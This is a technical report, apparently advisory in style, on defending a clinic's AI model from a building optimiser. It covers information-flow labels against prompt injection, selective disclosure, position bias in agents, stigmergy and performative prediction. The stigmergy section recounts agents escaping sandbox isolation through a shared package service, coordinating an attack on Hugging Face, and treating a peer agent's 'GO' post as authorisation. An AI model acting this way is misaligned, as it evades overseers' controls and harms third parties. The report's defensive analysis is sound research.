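AgentDojo contains 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging software, along with attacks hidden in the data. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on it with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. In these tests, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without label checks, and none succeeded against FIDES with label checks.

Two choices make this result less conclusive. The team marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the test shows that the checks work when the labels are right but doesn't show whether a clinic would label its data correctly. AgentDojo's scoring also counted three attacks against FIDES as successful, but the team discounted them after inspecting them. The kinds of attack it discounted include those that only change the text of a result, yet a false summary could still be harmful to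 a clinic that relies on the assistant's summaries.

Later systems also stopped nearly all attacks, at a similar cost. The rows below aren't directly comparable, because the tests and models differ.

| System | Test | Successful attacks without label checks | With checks | Tasks completed without label checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152 | 0 | 70–99% | 41–59% |
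| SPA | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 nano | 0.4% | 0% | 53% | 29% |
| Zhou and colleagues | AgentDojo messaging tasks, four models, forced attacks | 16–42% | 0% | 67–76% | 40–48% |
| Flowsh | 17 office tasks, GPT-6.2 Sol, forced attacks | 100% | 0% | 94% | 59% |

The ranges for FIDES cover the benchmark's four kinds of software, and those for Zhou and colleagues cover the four models. For FIDES, the agent without checks is an ordinary one that doesn't hide any data.

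SPA writes its whole plan before any tool runs, which stopped all but 4 of 949 attacks even without label checks. Adding the checks stopped the other four but cut the share of completed tasks almost in half, so at first sight the checks hardly seem worth having. About 53% of runs ended because SPA rejected the plan, usually because an untrusted result would have gone into a tool that required trusted input.

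But recent models resist AgentDojo's attacks too easily for the benchmark to show how much the checks help. Zhou and colleagues found that all four of their models resisted all 105 attacks in the messaging tasks without label checks. They then simulated the worst case by making an agent follow the attacker's instructions whenever it read them. Up to 42% of attacks succeeded without the checks, and none succeeded with them. Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh similarly, letting the attacker control the model's output as soon as the malicious text reached the model. These tests are better evidence for labels because the protection doesn't depend on how well a model resists manipulation.

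How much the checks reduce task completion also depends on the design. With checks on, Zhou and colleagues' system completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL. In CaMeL, the model that reads untrusted text can't use tools, while in their system it can use any tool that its label still permits.

Flowsh applies labels to shell commands, which are hard to check in advance because one command can start a script that reads and writes many files. While a command runs, Flowsh records the files it opens and the sites it contacts, and combines their labels into one label for the whole command. It holds back file changes until the command finishes. It can't take back a network request, so it checks each request before sending it. It stores the labels with the files, so the restrictions still apply in later sessions. In a speed test, each call took between 0.4 and 1 second, compared with less than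 0.1 seconds in an ordinary sandbox.

Flowsh completed all 18 runs of office tasks that used only trusted data, but just 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. When a person could approve actions that Flowsh would otherwise block, it completed 88% of runs, with 1.2 approvals per completed task. A permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety completed 96%, with 6.7 approvals per completed task.

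These figures assume a perfect approver who rejects every step of an attack and allows everything else. Real users are less careful. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's requests and pay less attention as they get more of them. Fewer requests might help people decide more carefully, but Kim and colleagues haven't tested this.

### Label creep

Part of the lost usefulness comes from label creep, the spread of restrictive labels until they block harmless actions. Flowsh, for example, treats a command that opens a secret file as having read the whole file, even if it read nothing. Flowsh also ignores the order of events within a command, so a file that the command wrote before it opened the secret one is labeled secret too. Any later command that reads that file inherits the label.

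Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated how labels spread through teams of agents in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. The November 2026 simulation contains no language model. Each agent has some tools, and each task is a random set of tool calls, usually 20, some of which need the results of others. The researchers marked some calls as sensitive. An agent becomes sensitive when it makes such a call or receives sensitive context, even if it only passes that context on to another agent. It then stays sensitive, because the simulation has no declassification. The researchers measured lost usefulness as the share of calls that introduce sensitive data or run on a sensitive agent.

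The researchers compared several ways of connecting five agents. Their ideal network had direct links between exactly those agents that needed each other's results. With four sensitive calls in each task, the loss exceeded the ideal by these amounts:

| Layout | Extra loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Star, with all messages going through a central agent | about 5 |
| Hierarchy, with managers above the working agents | about 4 |
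| Ring | about 3 |
| Full mesh, with every agent connected to every other | 0 |

Across nine layouts, those with a larger share of the possible links between agents almost always lost less usefulness (rank correlation −0.96). This direction follows from the model's assumptions, since direct links keep sensitive context away from agents that would only pass it on. With 4 sensitive calls out of 20, at least 20% of calls count as lost in any layout. Even the worst of the nine added only about 5 points to that minimum, so rearranging the agents can remove only a small part of the loss.

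Adding agents reduced the loss further, because each agent has its own context, but it also created more links to monitor. A full mesh has 10 links for 5 agents and 190 for 20. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents lowered the loss in every layout.

The simulation probably overstates the harm in one respect, because it counts every call by a sensitive agent as a loss, even calls that a real policy would allow. Still, Gregory and colleagues have good grounds to conclude that design alone isn't enough and that agents need some form of declassification. The clinic can at least have one agent read patient records and another read the bulletin, so that neither collects both labels.

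### What labels miss

Labels restrict only the flows that someone has arranged to track. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and the length of network messages from their guarantee. The side channels through the clinic's shared disk and processor stay open because the optimiser receives no labelled data over them.

Whether a program finishes can also reveal a secret. SPA stops a plan when a tool fails or a result has the wrong format. Suppose a plan has the quarantined model summarise a patient's record and then posts a routine public notice. If something in the record makes the summary fail, the notice never appears, and an outsider learns something about the record. SPA's check would allow this plan because the notice contains nothing secret and isn't inside a branch.

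Labels also don't limit resource use. Costa and colleagues mention that an attacker may want an agent to take more turns or call expensive tools. Their policies restrict only tool calls with consequences, so they wouldn't stop an overlong bulletin.

Labels can cover a storage channel if the designers have thought of it. Flowsh, for example, treats an attempt to create a file as reading the directory, because the attempt can reveal whether the file name already exists. But the attack on ChatGPT's memories worked through stored data that the app treated as the user's own, even though outside text could change it.

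A label can also be wrong. Flowsh gives all data from one website the same label, even if the site publishes material from many people. In the tests, Kim and colleagues labelled package repositories, from which programs download software, as trusted. A malicious package from one of them would have counted as trusted too. Costa and colleagues use an email's addresses to infer who may read it, but acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely.

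Even a correct label doesn't show that the information is complete. Suppose the clinic confirms that every closure in the bulletin is real and endorses the bulletin as trusted. The optimiser can still determine which patients the assistant moves by reporting only the closures that suit the building's other tenants.

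## Guard against selective information given to a local agent

The optimiser can use the bulletin to influence the clinic's assistant. It can publish false statements, such as a report of a closure that never happened. It can attempt prompt injection, which integrity labels help to contain. It can also publish only true statements but choose which ones the assistant gets, in what order and when. For example, it might report at once that room 4 has closed, but report the reopening only after the assistant has booked the day's patients.

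Neither capabilities nor labels stop this kind of selection. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and separates it from changing people's incentives or what they are able to do. By this definition, selecting the assistant's news is persuasion because it changes what the assistant believes, whereas keeping its disk busy changes what it can do.

### The prosecutor and the judge

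*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a sender can gain by choosing what information to produce, even if it reports everything truthfully and the receiver reasons perfectly. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes' rule, the correct way to update a probability on new evidence.

In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor gains from every conviction. He must by law report the full outcome of his investigation, but he decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the experts.

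If the investigation reveals nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If it reveals the truth every time, she convicts 30%. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also a share x of the innocent ones:

```
chance of guilt after an incriminating result = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x) ≥ 0.5    so    0.7x ≤ 0.3    so    x ≤ 3/7
```

He therefore picks an investigation that incriminates exactly 3/7 of innocent defendants. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates the 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and the judge convicts all 60.

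| Investigation | Convicted | Innocent but convicted | Guilty but acquitted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals nothing | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Reveals everything | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's choice | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

The judge knows how the investigation works and that the prosecutor designed it to get convictions. She still has no reason to ignore its result, since an incriminating result raises the probability of guilt from 30% to 50% and the other result proves innocence. But she reaches the correct verdict in 70 of 100 cases, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation, so the investigation benefits only the prosecutor.

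Bayes' rule limits the prosecutor because the judge's beliefs must average out to the 30% she started with. Here, 60% of cases leave her at 50% and the other 40% leave her at zero. The highest possible conviction rate is therefore the starting probability divided by the threshold, 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If the judge committed to a threshold of 90%, the rate would fall to 33%, and the prosecutor would have to design an investigation that incriminated only about 3 innocent defendants per 100 cases instead of 30. A receiver that can bind itself to a stricter standard gets better information, but it must sometimes refuse to act on evidence that it finds convincing.

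### The same numbers in the bulletin

Suppose the ventilation in room 4 fails on 30% of days, and the assistant moves patients out if the chance of a failure is at least 50%. The optimiser's objective favours an empty room, and the optimiser also runs the air check and publishes the result. The optimiser's vendor makes the alarm so sensitive that it goes off on every day with a failure and on 3/7 of the days without one.

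The bulletin then truthfully reports an alarm on 60% of days. The assistant moves the patients each time, and half of these moves are unnecessary. An auditor who compared the bulletin with the alarm's log would find no errors.

### When the assumptions fail

This result assumes that the sender commits to a reporting rule, and that the receiver knows the rule and has no other source of information.

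Commitment is realistic in some settings. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention clinical trials, which researchers must register before enrolling anyone if they want to publish in a major medical journal. A vendor can also commit itself through software, if the clinic can inspect the code that runs the air check and the vendor can't secretly change it.

In cheap talk, by contrast, the sender can say anything without penalty, whatever it knows. Kamenica and Lin (2024) explain in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that, with the same numbers, the judge then ignores the prosecutor and always acquits. If saying "guilty" led to convictions, he would say it about every defendant, and she would learn nothing from it. The prosecutor therefore benefits from rules that bind him. If those rules also required the investigation to treat all innocent defendants alike, he would choose an investigation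 that reveals everything, and the judge would convict 30% of defendants.

Many real senders are only partly committed. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a sender who can sometimes replace an official report with a message of its choice, without the receiver knowing when. If the prosecutor could do this in up to 3/7 of cases, he would still get his 60% conviction rate by making the official investigation more accurate. Above 3/7, the judge would stop believing any incriminating report and acquit everyone. A vendor that overrode the air check on one day in three might therefore lose no influence.

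If the receiver is wrong about the rule, the sender can do much better. A judge who believed that the investigation was always right would convict everyone if the prosecutor chose an investigation that incriminated everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that no other form of communication gives the sender more than their model does, but their proof applies only to receivers who interpret messages correctly.

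A receiver may also have to learn the rule from a limited number of past cases. According to *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025), a little of this uncertainty can help the judge, because the prosecutor then gives her more information than if she knew the rule exactly. At a rate of exactly 3/7, an unlucky sample would make his investigation look too unreliable to act on, so he needs a safety margin.

A second source of information weakens the sender's influence even if the first two assumptions hold. Suppose the clinic installs its own air sensor, which is right 90% of the time and whose errors are unrelated to the vendor's. Even with the best possible reporting rule, the vendor can now get patients moved on at most about 39% of days. The assistant makes the right decision on 90% of days instead of 70%, though it would do equally well by ignoring the bulletin and using only the clinic's sensor.

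### How order changes people's choices

The judge in the model uses everything she receives, but people looking through search results don't. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (2025) summarises studies of eye movements and clicks in which the top result got most of the attention and few users went past the first six or seven. Whoever sets the order can therefore in effect withhold a document by ranking it low, even though it remains available to everyone.

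*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments on this with 3,600 people in 39 countries. Participants read short, neutral biographies of David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the rivals in the 2015 British election, and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to use a mock search engine. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, half favouring Cameron and half favouring Miliband. One group saw the most pro-Cameron pages first, another saw the most pro-Miliband pages first, and a third saw the two kinds alternate.

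A biased order of results increased the number of people who chose the favoured candidate by 39.0%. The increase was 22.1% when a banner warned that the ranking was biased, and 13.8% when labels also showed which candidate each result favoured. Only alternating the results removed the effect. Noticing the bias was no protection, since people who noticed it without a warning shifted more than those who did not notice it.

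These percentages are relative increases, which can sound larger than they are. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) reported an experiment about whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous. The number of people who chose the favoured view rose by 25.0%, from 124 to 155 out of 246, or by about 13 percentage points. The increase was 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for whether people are born gay. The researchers included only people without strong opinions, so the results don't show that a ranking can change a settled view.

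It is also unclear whether order itself causes the shift. *This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) suggests that it may not, because participants seemed to adopt whichever view was in the majority among the results they examined. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but if it is right, reordering a list helps only when it changes which items the reader opens.

### Persuasion by AI models

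An AI model that talks with someone can choose its facts to suit that person. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people, who first used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It raised these arguments only when a conversation offered a natural opening. Others kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

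The single open conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of stealth moved them by 0.034. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were 21 percentage points and 1 percentage point, and the 1-point shift could have been due to chance.

Velez and colleagues attribute the difference to how rarely persuasive conversations arise naturally, but that can't be the whole explanation. In the stealth group, 40% of participants never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested economic topics to everyone. If the chatbot had no effect on those 40%, it moved the others by about 0.057 standard deviations, only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The stealth chatbot mentioned basic income only in passing, at most once in a relevant session, so its messages were probably weak as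 well as rare.

Open persuasion can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI had sizable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes.

The weak result for stealth shouldn't reassure the clinic much, because the assistant reads the bulletin every day and the bulletin is always about rooms, whereas a person can talk to a chatbot about something else.

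### AI agents as readers

Position and wording can also strongly affect AI agents' choices. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran over 80,000 trials in which 17 models chose between pairs of products in a simulated online shop. In some trials, the researchers added a sentence to one product's page, such as "This product is a best seller!" When the products had the same price and rating, such sentences made GPT-4o 62 percentage points more likely to choose the product, and GPT-5 53 points. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose whichever product it viewed first.

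Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more easily influenced than people, but their evidence on the added sentences is mixed. They compared the models with 30 people, who saw only pairs with their original prices and ratings. The added sentences shifted the people's choices by 9.9 points. In the same version of the test, the sentences shifted the choices of eight models by more than that and of nine models by less.

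Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed agents eight products in two rows of four and shuffled the positions at random. They estimate that a product Claude Sonnet 4 chose 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner would be chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 tended to choose products from the left column instead. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced the effect, which persisted when they received a plain ranked list of data instead of a web page.

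The team also had an AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. This raised the product's share of purchases by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on which model was buying. Most rewrites made no clear difference, but one added almost 24 points.

Allouah and colleagues also estimated how large a price increase a better position could offset. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but an increase of only about 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They didn't make the same estimate for the rewritten descriptions, but Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, estimated the effect of wording in terms of price. They added a sentence to one of two matched products and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. They swapped the products'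 positions so that a preference for the first option wouldn't distort the result.

In one comparison, one product had the sentence "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other had "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which state the same fact. GPT-4o accepted a price about 22% higher for the product with the first wording, Claude Sonnet accepted about 8% more, and Llama-3.3-70B showed no preference. We can't rank the models by gullibility from these numbers, because a model that gives little weight to price will accept a large premium even for a weak cue. In another test, the premium GPT-4o accepted ranged from 2.3% to 8.0% across twelve truthful rewrites of one product description.

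Most of the models in these tests are now old, and newer ones may respond differently. Allouah and colleagues found that an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top row. The clinic should therefore test its own assistant now and after every update.

### Defences and their costs

The assistant can ask its own questions instead of accepting whatever the optimiser sends. If it requests the state of every room each morning, with the time of the last change, it can see when an entry is missing. It should ask about all the rooms every time, because the optimiser could learn something about a patient from a question about one room.

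The assistant's choice of questions can also bias what it learns. In 21 studies reported in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) found that people's existing beliefs influence their search terms, and that the narrow results they get back limit how much they change their minds. Prompting users to correct for this had little effect. Changing search engines and chatbots to give broader answers worked better. A fixed list of questions would keep the assistant from asking only about what it already suspects, but would miss events that nobody thought to include, such as a burst pipe.

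Adding senders helps only if they are independent. Two bulletins that rely on the vendor's air check amount to one source. Adding senders can also make each one disclose less. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that, under some conditions, senders encourage each other to reveal more if they lose something by hiding or falsifying information. But if they lose something by disclosing verifiable information, each may leave disclosure to the others, and the receiver can be worse off with more senders. The clinic can reduce this risk by making it easy for the building's other tenants to report a fault.

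Random sampling can reveal a biased rule. Suppose a technician inspects room 4 on ten randomly chosen alarm days. If half of all alarms are false, the technician has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding a real fault every time. But the inspections cost money, and the vendor could change the alarm's settings afterwards.

The assistant can also check whether the order of a list affects its choice by making each decision twice, the second time with the list reversed. If the choice changes, position probably influenced it, and a nurse can decide. This doubles the computation and doesn't help with items the optimiser left off the list.

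Fixing a test in advance works best if the receiver chooses the test. If the clinic only requires the vendor to register its oversensitive alarm setting, the clinic gives the vendor the commitment that the prosecutor needed. In the model, the judge is right 70% of the time whether or not the prosecutor can commit. The judge gains only if someone else designs the investigation or she can insist on a better one. The clinic should therefore set the alarm's sensitivity itself, though it may not have the expertise.

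A narrow message format removes the choice of wording. If the bulletin has a field for "share returned", a sender can't choose between praising the 90% and warning about the 10%. But the assistant also loses explanations that might have been useful. The format also can't stop a sender from selecting information, because the prosecutor needs only one bit per case.

Clear instructions can also help. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, those recommendations had almost no effect. But the agents tended to treat any stated preference as decisive and neglect everything else. An instruction to distrust the optimiser might therefore make the assistant ignore a real ventilation failure.

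### Informing and manipulating

People disagree about when such influence becomes manipulation. Some hold that the sender only has to be truthful. Buecheler and colleagues apply this standard in their own work, using only sentences they stipulate to be true of the product. The standard is relatively easy to check and lets advocates and advertisers present their best case, but the vendor's oversensitive alarm also meets it.

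Another position is that the sender must be open about its aims and methods. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025), which applies Kamenica and Gentzkow's model to traffic, calls the model inherently transparent because the receiver knows what the sender wants and how it reports. This standard permits the prosecutor's conduct but not the stealth chatbot's. However, *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), in which language models write the prosecutor's reports, likens both concealing information and selectively presenting ambiguous evidence to manipulation. Kamenica and Gentzkow also describe a sender with "the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit".

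A third position is that the fairness of influence depends on how it works. Evidence that a receiver weighs correctly gives her a reason to act, whereas putting an option in the top row exploits a weakness in how she chooses. On this view too, the prosecutor persuades the judge fairly, and a seller who relies on position or wording manipulates the buyer. Defenders of nudges, small changes in how choices are presented, can reply that every list has to start with something. That is a good reason to tolerate an arbitrary order, but a weaker reason to tolerate one chosen to exploit the reader.

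Openness is the most useful standard for a contract with the vendor, because the clinic can demand to know the alarm's settings and the optimiser's objective. If the vendor hides them, it deceives the clinic even though every bulletin is true. But openness protects only a receiver who can act on the knowledge, for instance by demanding a better test. The judge knows everything about the prosecutor's methods, yet 30 of every 100 defendants are innocent people who go to prison. Those people never agreed to the prosecutor's investigation, and the clinic's patients haven't agreed to the alarm settings either.

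## Watch for influence through the shared environment

The optimiser can also change what the clinic's assistant does without sending it a message. If it books every free room on Friday morning, the assistant finds no free rooms on the room list and gives Friday's patients appointments for the following week. The list is accurate, and the optimiser has used only its right to book rooms. The capability graph and the clinic's policy both allow this.

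One party can influence another through their shared environment by adding or removing options, as the optimiser does with rooms. It can also leave marks where others will read them, such as in a shared folder, or change the events a program later learns from.

### A test for influence and incentive

To judge a case, the clinic can draw a causal diagram and check whether a directed path leads from the optimiser's action to the assistant's decision, and whether the optimiser's score depends on what happens along that path.

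Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make the second question exact. Their causal influence diagrams contain a decision, a utility (the score that the decision-maker tries to maximise) and other variables, with an arrow for each direct causal effect. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy:

```
E[ U with X as it would be under decision d | observations ]  ≠  E[ U | observations ]
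```

On the left, only X changes to the value it would have had under another decision d, while the actual decision stays the same. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. The incentive is impossible without such a path, but a path doesn't prove that the incentive exists. An earlier paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), gives the same criterion but uses the shorter name "control incentive" for the incentive.

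Suppose the vendor scores the optimiser on rent from the other tenants, minus the cost of the extra ventilation that a room needs when the clinic sees patients there:

```
bookings --> rent --------------------------------------------------> score
bookings --> free rooms --> assistant's appointments --> ventilation --> score
```

The answer to both questions is yes. Suppose the optimiser's best plan is to book all six free rooms. The clinic can recalculate the score with those bookings in place but with the appointments the assistant would have made if the rooms had been free. This combination is impossible in a real building, but the calculation isolates the part of the score that depends on the assistant. Ventilation would cost more with those appointments, so the optimiser gains by keeping patients away, even without counting any rent it earns.

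Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Posts can change a user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system may have an incentive to manipulate opinions. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The vendor could similarly penalise the optimiser for the ventilation that the clinic's appointments would have needed before the optimiser was installed, so that actual appointments no longer affect the score.

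But the optimiser might still book all six rooms, because the tenants pay for them. Everitt and colleagues don't count such side effects as incentives, but the patients would wait just as long. The clinic therefore needs to ask the second question to find out whether a different score might help, and the first to find out whether the assistant needs protection anyway.

| Optimiser's action | Path to the assistant's decision | Possible gain along the path |
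|---|---|---|
| Books the free rooms | Fewer rooms, so later appointments | Lower ventilation costs |
| Leaves a file in a shared folder | The assistant finds the file and uses it | Depends on whether the file changes which rooms the assistant uses |
| Withholds afternoon rooms for months | The assistant learns that mornings work better | A clinic that is easier to forecast |

The test depends on the arrows in the diagram being correct. It doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and it works poorly when causal relationships change. For example, if the assistant learns to reserve rooms earlier, the clinic has to redraw the diagram.

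### Marks that other agents find

Stigmergy is biologists' term for coordination through traces in a shared environment, and it comes from research on how termites build nests. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) describes its four components: an agent that acts, a medium that preserves traces, the trace itself, and a rule that links traces to later actions. Agents can coordinate this way without knowing about each other.

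In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents coordinate like this without any hint that others exist. Each run had four agents with short arithmetic tasks and a shared store for notes, which the instructions described as part of the agent's own workspace. Two of the agents each held half of one problem. In one run, the first was given 861298 and the second 659838, and neither could see the other's number. Each had to add up the digits of its own number and report the product of the two sums.

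Both agents saved their own sum, looked at the store again, found the other's sum and correctly answered 1,326. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read another agent's entry in all 50 runs of the main study, but in only 1 of 50 when the researchers removed the instruction to check again before submitting. Giving each agent a private store with the same commands reduced the number of runs in which both agents answered correctly from 49 to 0, and from 47 to 0 in a second, independently built version of the experiment.

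Other models behaved differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 read other agents' entries in all 40 of its valid runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in none of its 50. Most of the variation came from whether the agents wrote anything down. Across both versions, an agent's listing of the store showed another agent's entry in 501 runs, and agents then read such an entry in 493 of them.

An agent can read a mark without changing its decision. Two agents with unrelated tasks happened to save their answers under the same name. One read the other's answer, 77, judged it incorrect and submitted its own. The study also doesn't show that any agent wrote for another's benefit. The paired agents couldn't solve their problem alone, so they had an unusually good reason to use whatever they found.

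In 2026, agents at OpenAI used shared state in this way outside such an experiment. OpenAI was training and testing the agents in sandboxes meant to keep most of them apart, but the sandboxes shared a service for installing software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message there to 12 May, when an agent left a note asking others for a missing file. Communication often began when an agent stored a note or file for its own later use, and other agents noticed it and realised they could use the service to collaborate. In July, agents with different tasks used the service to share discoveries and divide up work, and some entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

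METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR members and a contractor from Redwood Research, also describes agents coordinating on a shared, unsanctioned message board. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite the paper's count of roughly 1,200 agents on the board between 7 and 13 July, about 700 of which took part in the attack.

OpenAI rebuilt the package service in early July after an outage, and the rebuild happened to erase the messages. By 8 July, agents had started a new board by putting messages in directory names. They could do this because they still shared a place to write.

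The marks also changed decisions. One agent paused because it thought the next step was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. Other agents that read the board refused to take part. An integrity label could have recorded that the post came from an agent that was not entitled to give permission.

OpenAI believes the behaviour came from training in which agents learned to work in teams. Its remedies include more isolated sandboxes and training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions. Isolation is more dependable because it removes the shared medium, whereas training has to work for every agent that might read a mark.

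Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend that operators separate the state that agents share, give each agent its own prefix for names, and log every access. Prefixes prevent accidental collisions and logs help people notice a message board, but only separation closes the channel. The clinic should therefore give the assistant a private folder for its notes, though it can't separate the rooms in the same way.

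### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that influence their own outcomes. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that arise when people act on its predictions, and ℓ for the penalty for errors:

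```
performative risk:  PR(θ)  = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over data Z from D(θ)
retraining:         θ_next = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over Z from D(θ_now)
stable point:       retraining on D(θ) gives the same θ again
```

Suppose the optimiser predicts how often the clinic will use the building's rooms, and makes more rooms available when it forecasts more use. Without the optimiser, the clinic would use 70% of morning slots and 30% of afternoon slots. The optimiser forecasts 50% plus θ for mornings and 50% minus θ for afternoons. The assistant can't use rooms that the optimiser withholds, so actual use moves by a quarter of θ in the direction of the forecast.

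In Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin, the natural bias μ is 0.2 and the feedback strength ε is 0.25. Retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), while performative risk is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

| Stage | Forecast, morning / afternoon | Actual use, morning / afternoon | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast not yet in use | 70% / 30% | 70% / 30% | 0.210 |
| First forecast in use | 70% / 30% | 75% / 25% | 0.190 |
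| After one retraining | 75% / 25% | 76% / 24% | 0.181 |
| Stable point | 77% / 23% | 77% / 23% | 0.179 |
| Lowest possible error | 90% / 10% | 80% / 20% | 0.170 |

At the stable point, the forecasts match what happens, so an auditor who checked their accuracy would find nothing wrong. But the clinic uses its afternoon rooms 22% less than it would have without the optimiser, which is hard on patients who can't come in the morning.

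An optimiser that accounted for its own effect on the clinic would go further and forecast 90% and 10%. These forecasts are wrong by 10 percentage points each way, but the exaggeration makes the clinic's behaviour easier to predict. The optimiser would then have a control incentive on the assistant's appointments. Simple retraining doesn't optimise for that influence, because it treats each new batch of data as given.

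Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model, meaning that ε is below a limit that depends on the shape of the penalty. In the clinic example, each round reduces the distance to the stable point to a quarter of what it was. With stronger feedback, retraining may never converge. For example, if the outcome is always 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, retraining alternates forever between forecasts of 0 and 1.

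Real data also change for other reasons. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the theory to data that change both in response to the model and independently of it. A new bus timetable could also reduce afternoon visits, and the clinic couldn't distinguish the two causes using its appointment records alone.

An outside party can also deliberately change the data that someone else's model uses. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of customers who change their financial details to get a better credit rating. If the assistant learns patients' preferred times from past appointments, the optimiser can influence what the assistant learns by choosing which rooms to leave free.

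### From simulations to field experiments

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) is an early study of when a learner starts to exploit its influence on its own data. In its small test, a bad prediction of one number made another number easier to predict later. Learners given ordinary training passed the test by ignoring this opportunity. When an outer process regularly replaced the worst learners with copies of the best, the learners often exploited the opportunity, although their measure of success was the same. Moving learners between copies of the environment solved the problem in the small tests but didn't work well in a simulated news recommender.

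*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises 2022 work formalising the related worry that recommenders gain an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

More recent field experiments show that such feedback can have large and lasting effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that promoted videos of celebrities telling people to go to sleep. Users randomly assigned to the campaign used the platform 14.75% more late at night and 2.18% more overall. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

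Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had previously shown some users too few celebrity videos to detect their interest in them. The campaign provided the missing data, and the recommender then showed these users more related content. A temporary change to the data a learner receives can therefore alter its behaviour after the change ends, even contrary to the intentions of whoever made the change.

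In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. Users also followed more conservative activists, and kept following them after the algorithm was off. Earlier experiments that turned off the algorithm on Meta's platforms had found no political effects. The X experiment shows that the feed influenced opinions, which answers the first question of the causal test, but it doesn't show that the algorithm scored better by changing them.

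For AI assistants, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer to the second question. It examined a preference model, which predicts the replies people will like and is used to help train assistants. Choosing replies that the model rated higher did not substantially change the share that could disempower users. This is some evidence against a strong incentive, but the paper warns that such models may capture momentary satisfaction and miss effects that take longer to appear.

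### Which effects count as interference

Every booking leaves somebody with fewer rooms, so the clinic can't forbid all side effects. It has to decide what to compare the optimiser's actions with. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review three possible baselines for AI systems, and the clinic could add an agreed share as a fourth:

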